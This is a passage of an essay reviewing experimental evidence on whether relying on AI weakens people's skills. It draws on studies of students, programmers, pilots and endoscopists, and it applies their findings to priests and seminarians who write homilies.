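Margondai and colleagues suggest that organisations test whether people are checking by planting errors and counting how many they catch. A priest could try this by asking a friend to slip a misquoted verse or a weak argument into some of his AI drafts. The number he catches would be a better guide to how much he thinks than his own impression.

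If a priest caught nearly all the errors in the drafts, that would be good evidence that he was still thinking, but weaker evidence that he was maintaining his ability to write a homily himself. Checking and writing both require him to judge whether one paragraph follows from another, but writing also requires him to think of something to say. People mostly improve at what they practise, so a priest who checks drafts every week will probably stay good at checking them, but he will get almost no practice at starting from the readings and a blank page.

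## Are people less able afterwards, when the AI is taken away?

Often they are, at least for the next few minutes. In several experiments, people who got answers from AI then did worse without it than people who had worked alone. But in a series of larger experiments on writing, people who practised with AI later wrote better without it than people who had practised alone. Writing is closer to preparing a homily than arithmetic or programming is.

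Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were learning or practising something, so it is mostly about failing to learn a skill (never-skilling). That makes it more relevant to a seminarian than to a priest who has preached for thirty years.

### What a lower score means

Researchers study this by letting some people use AI for a task while others do without, then taking the AI away and giving everyone the same test. Most researchers decide at random who gets AI, so a difference in the test scores is probably due to the AI.

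People who used AI can score lower than people who didn't without having got worse. Suppose two seminarians would each get 40 marks out of 100 for a homily in September. One writes ten practice homilies himself and gets 60 at Christmas. The other has a chatbot write his ten, learns a little from reading them, and gets 50. He now preaches worse than his classmate but better than he did in September. He would have lost ability only if his mark had fallen below 40.

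Many researchers report the gap between two groups as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. If d is 0.4, the average person in the better group scores higher than about two thirds of the other group.

### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students in high school mathematics classes. Some practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had safeguards meant to protect their learning. A third group had no AI.

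Students with GPT Base did better during practice than students without AI. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. If those students had averaged 60, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 50. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm.

Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani teaches, explains that the GPT Base students relied on the software to solve the problems and didn't learn the underlying mathematics well enough for the exam. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the students' conversations with the chatbot included at least one request for a solution, and that the students didn't realise their performance had suffered. So people's own impressions are a poor guide to whether they would pass Leo's test of managing if AI "disappeared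 tomorrow".

Knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it either. In a later study by Hamsa Bastani and others, students training to play a game learned less when they could ask for AI help whenever they liked. In interviews afterwards, they said they had understood that this would happen. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on", but the students asked for help anyway when they reached a difficult position. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap in performance was still there weeks after the training ended, whereas most of this research tests people much sooner.

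### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers in a project supported by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. All of them had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, ready-made Python code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them had instructions and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

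The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap may be slightly smaller, since Shen and Tamkin also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the effect is fairly large (d = 0.74). The AI group didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some of them spent several minutes working out what to ask the AI.

The AI group learned less about Trio in the same half hour, and this was true of programmers with seven or more years of experience as well as those with fewer. They hadn't lost any skill, because nobody in either group knew Trio beforehand.

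Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the AI group's screens and found six ways of using the chatbot.

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
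| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the chatbot. Those who asked more questions may have been more curious or able, and might have scored well anyway. But the differences are large, and they suggest that people can use AI and still learn if they try to understand what it produces.

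The lowest scores suggest that writing one's own draft and having AI correct it is not always safe. The four programmers in the bottom row wrote code but relied on the chatbot to find what was wrong with it. A seminarian who pastes in each weak paragraph and accepts the repaired version would be doing much the same. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, while those with AI typically ran into one. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors.

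The programmers who copied out the chatbot's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it and scored no better. So a priest who copies out a chatbot's homily by hand may feel that he has worked on it without learning much about writing homilies.

The scores of the two people who got 86% are less reassuring for a preacher than they look. Participants had to explain, read and correct code in the quiz, but never write any, because the researchers didn't want to penalise small syntax errors. Someone who had asked good questions about the chatbot's code could therefore get a high mark without being able to write it. Similarly, a seminarian could pass an exam on criticising homilies without being able to write one.

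### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot beside the questions. It already had the answers, and they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The whole experiment took about 13 minutes.

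On those last three problems, people whose AI had been taken away got 57% right, compared with 73% for people who had worked alone throughout (d = 0.42). The first group also skipped more of the problems, 20% compared with 11%.

The first experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could easily get three right without understanding fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. Some of the gap probably arose because the weakest people stayed in the AI group but were removed from the other.

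The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap narrowed, with the AI group scoring 71% and the others 77% (d = 0.19), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment used reading questions from the SAT entrance test. After five questions with AI, participants got 76% of the next three right on their own, compared with 89% for the others (d = 0.42), and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. Interpreting a passage is closer to a priest's work than solving fractions is, but this was the smallest of the three experiments, with 168 people in the final analysis.

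The researchers also asked participants in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot.

| Second experiment | Share of AI group | Right answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Didn't use the AI | 12% | 89% |
| Comparison group, no AI available | – | 77% |

People who ignored the chatbot scored 89%, against 77% for people who never had one, though the two groups had much the same experience. The most likely reason is that keener or more able people chose not to use it. If so, people who asked for answers may also have been less keen or less able from the start, which would weaken the evidence that hints are harmless and answers are not. The three groups did about equally well on the test beforehand, but that test had only three easy questions.

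It also seems unlikely that anyone forgot how to do fractions in ten minutes. A loss of patience would better explain why people who had mainly asked for answers did worse than they had on their own initial test. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and they could skip questions without penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect that speed, and doing the same work unaided then feels harder than it used to.

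If that is right, the experiments fit the fear in Leo's encyclical that quick answers will extinguish people's desire to ask questions better than they fit his remark about muscles. An impatient priest still has to preach on Sunday, but he can settle for the first passable idea. These experiments can't show whether this kind of impatience lasts until the next day, let alone whether it builds up over years.

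Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. They varied the cost of asking for AI help, and participants asked more often when it was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

### Better letters after less work

In an October 2025 survey, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 28 agreed that AI makes people learn less, and 79% agreed that it makes people lazier. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports this survey along with three experiments that support the belief that AI makes people lazier but contradict the belief that it makes them learn less.

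In the main experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a bad cover letter and then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and making a text easy to read. Some then practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to those principles, others practised on the same letter without the tool, and a third group didn't practise. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

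People who practised with AI pressed about a quarter as many keys as those who practised alone, and said they had made less effort. But they wrote better letters in the test (d = 0.38), and when most of the participants took another test a day later, the advantage was just as large (d = 0.41). When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two thirds predicted that practising alone would work better.

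This result is awkward for the exercise argument. People who had practised alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all. If ability came simply from mental effort, the people who worked harder should have learned more. But the solo practice lasted only about four minutes, and the only feedback on it was one improvement an AI suggested afterwards. The result therefore tells us little about a seminarian who writes homilies for years and gets comments from a teacher.

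Lira and colleagues think the AI group learned from a good example. To test this in a later experiment, they showed some people an AI-rewritten letter without letting them edit it. These people improved as much as those who had used the tool, and more than those who had practised alone (d = 0.37). Seeing the principles applied in a letter seems to have taught people more than trying to apply the principles themselves.

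In another experiment, 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience revised participants' letters and commented on them. In the final test, people who had used AI examples instead did slightly better than those the editors had helped (d = 0.20), and clearly better than people who had looked for examples and tips on Google (d = 0.46).

The size of the benefit depends on how it is measured. The researchers had another AI model score the letters on the same five principles the AI tool had applied. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ones, but good writing involves more than following these principles. In the main experiment, people also compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview. They chose those who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had practised alone. The AI group had no advantage over the professional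 editors' pupils on this measure.

### Would good examples teach someone to preach?

Some of what makes a homily good is visible on the page. A seminarian who has just learned that a homily should make one main point, in plain words and a clear order, could paste in a rambling draft and see how a chatbot tightens it. He would probably learn something, as people did with cover letters. Augustine, too, thought good examples taught eloquence better than rules did.

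But participants in these experiments started every task with somebody else's letter to improve, so they never had to decide what to say. For a preacher, that is closest to revising. He also has to read the passages, think about his parish and choose a point, and a finished homily doesn't show how he did that or which true and interesting things he decided to leave out. Lira and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it.

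Cover letters also resemble one another, so someone who has seen one good letter has a pattern for the next. A preacher, by contrast, speaks to many of the same people every week about different readings. If he learned a single pattern from a chatbot, such as an anecdote followed by three lessons, and used it each time, parishioners would soon notice.

A seminarian can also find good examples without AI, by listening to a good preacher or reading a printed collection. The advantage of AI is that it can rewrite his own draft in seconds, so he can compare the two versions line by line. That may be one reason people learned more from the AI tool than from searching for examples on Google. A good teacher can also rewrite his draft, but isn't available late on a Saturday night.

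Examples may also teach less when nobody has explained what they illustrate. Shen and Tamkin describe an earlier experiment in which AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcoming emails, but the improvement didn't carry over when they wrote alone. The participants in the cover-letter experiments had all had a lesson on the five principles beforehand, so they knew what to look for. Nobody tested whether the AI letters would have taught them anything without that lesson.

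### Telling people what they are handing over

If harm depends on how people use AI, telling them how their use affects their practice might help. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 people in Britain. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their predictions and analysis plan before collecting any data.

Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group never had AI. The other four had a chatbot that explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only to people who explicitly asked for it. After each problem, two of these four groups saw a short message describing how they had used the chatbot, what this meant for their practice, and what to watch for next time. The message didn't tell them to use the chatbot less. Two of the four groups, including one that got the messages, earned fewer points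 for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Someone who gets half the questions right has odds of 1, and someone who gets three out of four right has odds of 3. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

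Averaged over everyone with the chatbot, the messages cut requests for full answers from about one problem in six to one in nine, and raised test scores from about 60% to 66%. The odds ratios were 0.47 for asking for a full answer and 1.51 for getting a test question right without AI. With these ratios, a 50% chance of asking for the answer would fall to about 32%, and a 50% chance of getting a question right would rise to about 60%.

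This evidence is weaker than the two ratios suggest. The 95% range for the test result ran from 0.98 to 2.33, which includes 1 (no effect), and the range for asking for answers only just reached 1. Both results were statistically significant because the researchers had planned to look for an effect in one direction only, and both would narrowly have missed significance on the more usual two-sided test. The points scheme had no significant effect on either outcome, although people who had it used the chatbot less.

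The messages also only brought people back to the level they would have reached without AI. People who got them without the points scheme scored 67% in the test, compared with 65% for people who had practised without a chatbot. GPT Tutor similarly protected the school students from harm but didn't put them ahead.

Having the chatbot did no significant harm in this experiment. People who had it without messages or points scored 62%, three percentage points below the group without AI, though the range of uncertainty included a substantial loss. Liu and colleagues found a different result with the same kind of problem, and Maier and colleagues think this is because their own chatbot gave a full answer only when asked. Fewer than 40% of the people with the plain chatbot ever asked for one. They also knew from the start that they would take a test without AI, which gave them a reason to practise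 that a priest who expects to keep his chatbot doesn't have.

### When does AI help people learn?

| Experiment | Task | What AI supplied | Unassisted performance, compared with no AI | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | School mathematics | Solutions on request | Grades 17% lower | Later exam |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | School mathematics | Help with safeguards | Little or no harm | Later exam |
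| Shen and Tamkin | New programming tool | Code or explanations | Worse, d = 0.74 | Straight after |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions, reading | Instant answers | Worse, d = 0.19 to 0.42 | Straight after |
| Lira and colleagues | Cover letters | A rewritten letter | Better, d = 0.38, then 0.41 | Straight after, then a day later |
| Maier and colleagues, no messages or points | Fractions | Guidance, answers on request | No significant difference | Straight after |

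This pattern seems to depend on whether people can see in the AI's work how to do the next task themselves. Being told by a chatbot that 3/4 minus 1/6 is 7/12 doesn't help someone with the next subtraction, but seeing AI cut half the words from their letter does show them how to shorten another. Effort alone can't explain the pattern, since people who practised cover letters with AI worked less and learned more. Complete answers aren't always harmful either, because the AI tool gave these people a complete letter.

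Explanations and hints can help even in mathematics. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment with 274 people that compared hints from ChatGPT with hints from human tutors and with no help. Only the people who got ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, though the difference between the two kinds of hint wasn't significant.

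An average over all uses of AI can hide these differences. Maier and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of programming studies in which generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned. Some of those people may have learned more and others less, so the average is little help to a seminarian who needs to know how a particular use of AI would affect him.

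People also differ in how well they judge their own progress. In a review of research on learning with generative AI, Microsoft (2025) warns that students can be overconfident about how well they have mastered a skill, as the students with GPT Base apparently were. By contrast, the cover-letter writers who had used AI didn't rate their writing more highly than the others did.

### Minutes of practice, years of preaching

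Most of these participants used AI for less than an hour and took the test immediately. The follow-up came a day after the cover-letter experiment and some weeks after the game training. The nutrition experiment by Mittal and colleagues lasted eight days. All of these periods are far shorter than a seminary course.

Researchers can't calculate the effect of a year of AI use by multiplying the effect of ten minutes. A small daily loss of practice might add up, as Liu and colleagues fear, or people might notice that they are struggling and change how they use AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled studies of university students, found no significant difference between the effects of longer and shorter periods of use. This finding is relevant here only to the extent that the students took their tests without AI.

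The tools have also changed. Shen and Tamkin used a chatbot that responded only when asked, and they expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which can do a whole task with hardly any human involvement. An agent could email a priest a finished homily every Friday without him having to think of a question.

A more important limit is that these people were mostly learners. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* distinguishes people who are still forming a skill from those who already have it. Controlled experiments mostly involve the first group. Records of AI use at work mostly involve the second, and they don't show who is learning what. Failing to learn a skill and losing it later may have different causes. A learner who skips the hard part of a task never builds the ability, but someone with decades of practice may keep it for a long time without using it, just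 as people who learned to swim as children can usually still swim as adults.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early research shows short-term differences in specific tasks but doesn't establish a persistent decline once the AI is gone. None of these experiments therefore confirms Leo's claim that people *lose* their intelligence if they don't exercise it. They support a premise he didn't state, that people may not develop an ability if a machine does the work while they are learning.

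### What this means for seminarians

Students write practice homilies to learn, so having a chatbot write one defeats the purpose. The case against AI is much simpler here than for a parish priest's Sunday homily, which has some value to other people no matter who drafts it.

The experiments suggest that a seminarian should write his own draft before using AI, rather than avoid AI completely. He should then ask the chatbot what is unclear, or have it rewrite one paragraph and work out why the new version is better. After that, he should put the chatbot's version away and write the next homily without it. Lira and colleagues mention evidence that people learn more if they try a task themselves before using AI than if they use AI first.

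Seminary teachers can't rely on good homilies as proof that a student is learning. Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on how well people solved puzzles with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. A teacher who hears only polished, AI-assisted homilies would probably overestimate his students in the same way. He could find out more by giving the class a set of readings and two hours to write a homily without phones.

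Telling students not to use AI may achieve little. In an early trial of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. These programmers were paid participants recruited online who had no reason to care about Trio, and a man who expects to preach for forty years has a much better reason to practise. But motivation may not be enough, since the students who kept clicking for help with their game also wanted to win.

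Some priests are in a similar position to seminarians. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, a professional can be an expert at one thing and a learner at another, like an experienced programmer who is new to Trio. A priest who has preached in Italian for decades and now has to preach in Spanish, or to six-year-olds, is partly a learner again. If he has a chatbot write those homilies from the start, he may never become good at them, even if his Italian homilies remain as good as ever.

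## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already have?

People lose trained skills when they stop using them, and they usually lose thinking skills faster than physical ones. It is much less clear that AI makes experienced professionals lose their skills. In the best-known study, Polish doctors became worse at finding precancerous growths without AI after their clinics introduced it, but later studies in Norway and Japan found no decline.

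Most priests already know how to preach, so research on experienced professionals fits Leo's warning about losing an ability better than the experiments on learners do. But none of this research is about preaching or any other kind of writing.

### How fast do unused skills fade?

Researchers usually measure skill decay by teaching people a task, leaving them without practice for a while and then testing them again. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles. According to Tatel's summary in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), people tested within a day had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by 1.40 standard deviations, which means the average person would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

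The figure for a year is weakly supported because only about four of the results (2%) came from gaps of more than a year. Half came from gaps of a week or less.

Performance fell more on mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). Composing a homily is mostly mental work, so this finding is worrying for a priest who stops doing it. But the mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with preaching.

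A later meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the size of the loss. According to Tatel, it also found that performance declined less on tasks with many different steps (0.26) than on tasks with few (0.50). That is more encouraging for preachers, since preparing a homily has many steps.

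The largest meta-analysis is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 457 reports about skills that involve movement, including medical procedures. After about six and a half months without regular use, people had lost half the accuracy they gained in training. After about 13 months, they had lost half the speed they gained. Someone whose accuracy had risen from 40% to 80% would be back at about 60% after half a year.

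These figures don't show how long a priest's preaching skill would last, because they cover only skills with a physical part and measure losses against what people gained in training. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a first-aid and life-support test two years after qualifying. Those students had taken a course, whereas an older priest may have written well over a thousand homilies. Researchers disagree on how much extra practice protects a skill. One meta-analysis found that people remembered more if they kept practising after they had mastered a task, but Arthur and colleagues found little evidence of this, partly because most studies didn't record how thoroughly people had learned.

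### How quickly do people relearn?

Some of the earliest researchers on skill decay experimented on themselves. In a study published in 1906, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then practised again for 11 days. Another researcher learned to type over five months and tested himself after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80.

According to Tatel, people in these early studies usually couldn't match their old performance when they started again, but they relearned the skill in less time than they had needed to learn it. So they had kept something even when their first attempts after the break were poor. Muscles and brain connections recover in a similar way after a cast comes off.

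If preaching works the same way, a priest who gave up his chatbot after five years might preach a few weak homilies and then improve quickly. It would be too strong to say he had lost the skill. But the early experiments mostly studied typing and juggling, and only a handful of people took part.

Occasional practice may also slow the loss. Tatel found signs of this, though many studies keep poor records of how much people practice between tests. A priest who writes his own homily once a month might therefore keep much more of his skill than one who never does.

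### Airline pilots

Most research on skill decay is about people who have stopped doing a task altogether. A priest who uses a chatbot is more like an airline pilot, who keeps flying while a machine does part of the work.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had trained extensively in flying by hand, but only two still practised, at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the steering guidance display switched off. None practised navigating with the older radio beacons that the flight computer had largely replaced.

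The pilots had kept most of their ability to fly by hand. As they approached the airport area with both aids off, they left their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They made more mistakes with speed and altitude than they did on autopilot, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment. They made mistakes because they didn't check their charts, work out where they were or decide what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of all this is "flat-out intellectual work".

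The researchers also made instruments fail without triggering the usual warnings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but often didn't identify the problem in time. When the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning came on.

These results resemble those of a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' physical skills held up well, but they got worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. Casner and colleagues think today's rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if he wants to fly by instruments, which takes more thought.

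By analogy, a priest who reads out a chatbot's homily every Sunday would keep his voice and timing but get worse at deciding what comes next in an argument. The comparison is loose because the pilots were following a published route, while a homily has no correct sequence that a priest could forget.

Casner and colleagues also did not test the same pilots before they relied on automation, and had no comparison group that flew without it, so the pilots may always have made some of these mistakes. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, which suggests that lack of practice was not the whole problem.

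Attention may also have mattered. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and the researchers suggest that pilots can keep their thinking skills by closely following what the automation does. If so, a priest who questions every paragraph of a chatbot's draft might keep more of his skill than one who merely approves it. But some pilots may have been less attentive than others even without automation.

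### Taking over from a machine

Bainbridge (1983) described how operators in factories and power stations can lose their skills when their work is automated. An operator watches an automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong. He then needs manual skill to steady the process and thinking skill to find the fault, but automation has taken away the daily work that kept him in practice. In a passage quoted in *AI and the ironies of automation*, she concluded that a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring a machine "may now be an inexperienced one".

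Bishop Figueroa was in a position similar to the operator's when he had to preach at a few minutes' notice. If he had relied on chatbots for years, he might have had to accept the AI homily or improvise badly.

More often, the chatbot would work but produce the wrong homily. If a child in the parish died on Saturday night, the priest might have to replace a cheerful draft about the wedding at Cana by morning. He would have to write without much help, in a week when the homily mattered more than usual. Still, the stakes are lower than for a chemical plant operator, because a parish will forgive a short, clumsy homily.

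### The Polish colonoscopies

The most direct evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Endoscopists are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

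In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

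| | Before AI | After AI, without using it | After AI, using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients out of every 100 than before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.6 to 10.5 fewer, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

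Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI. If so, they hadn't noticed the change, or at least hadn't told him about it.

### Was AI to blame?

Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

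The most obvious change was in the doctors' workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

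The patients were also slightly younger after AI was introduced, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients from the waiting lists may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

The rate for examinations with AI, 25.3%, was also below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI, though this difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may have lost skill that the software only partly replaced. But if they were rushed, or if fewer of their patients had adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen without any loss of skill.

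Another objection is that two other measures didn't fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues think is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination is weak support for their view because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is better support because it didn't fall at all. But advanced adenomas were rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

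Much of the drop also came from a few doctors. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and the researchers acknowledge that unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even if AI did cause the decline, lack of exercise is an unlikely reason for it. The number of examinations the doctors did without AI fell by less than a fifth, and they did many others with it. People with decades of experience would hardly forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months of regular practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with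 AI, as if they were waiting for the software to point things out.

This is a problem of attention, and it could appear and disappear quickly. It fits the muscle comparison poorly, since these doctors were using their skill every week.

### Studies that found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

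The researchers counted the percentage of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three improved, as one might expect if AI had made no difference. But the range of uncertainty for this group included a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

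Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If AI makes doctors less attentive only while they are used to having it, the effect might wear off after they stop using it. For priests, that would mean habits formed with a chatbot are reversible.

The tool also did not measurably help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have depended on it. A priest who gets a complete homily in 30 seconds has much more reason to rely on his software.

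*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, covered a longer period. From 2021 to 2023, a Japanese hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 similar patients. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas maintained a higher detection rate in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

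An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal" but points out that it came from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI, and suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be a serious fault in the software, but it isn't evidence that doctors lose skill when they work without it.

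The Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials to test whether the effect is real. They were replying to letters, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). After the Norwegian and Japanese results, a lasting loss of skill looks less likely than it did in 2025, at least for doctors who still do many examinations without AI.

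### How much is a homily like a colonoscopy?

A priest who takes whole drafts from a chatbot hands over much more of his work than the doctors did.

| | What the machine does | What the person still does alone | How mistakes come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Steers and navigates | Some flying by hand | Alarms, often within minutes |
| Polish endoscopist | Marks possible growths | Whole examinations on days without AI | Clinic statistics, or a later cancer |
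| Priest using whole drafts | Chooses the point and writes the text | Delivery, and perhaps other writing | Possibly never |

The endoscopist still steers the camera, examines the bowel and removes what he finds. The priest may compose nothing for months, so he is closer to the pilots, none of whom practised the older kind of navigation. If lack of practice causes the loss, he should lose more than the Polish doctors did. A priest who wrote his own homily every other Sunday would be in much the same position as those doctors.

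The lapses of attention that may explain the Polish result are less of a danger to a priest writing a homily. A doctor can miss a growth without knowing it was there, but a priest knows when he has no homily. He also has hours or days to correct what he has written, while a doctor may see a growth for only a few seconds.

A priest would find it harder to tell whether he was getting worse, because nobody tracks the quality of homilies the way the Polish centres could track adenoma detection. Even with that data, Romańczyk didn't expect the decline.

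Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who get reliable help with one task will naturally practise it less and give more attention to others, which they call "skill reallocation". They think this is harmless if hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the software off. A priest could similarly write one homily a month without help and ask a frank friend whether those homilies were getting worse.

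### Has anyone followed preachers?

No published study seems to have tested experienced preachers or other writers without AI, then retested them after months or years of using it. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) looks at how professional writers' work changes depending on whether they see AI as a rival or a collaborator, but it doesn't show whether they write worse after they stop using AI.

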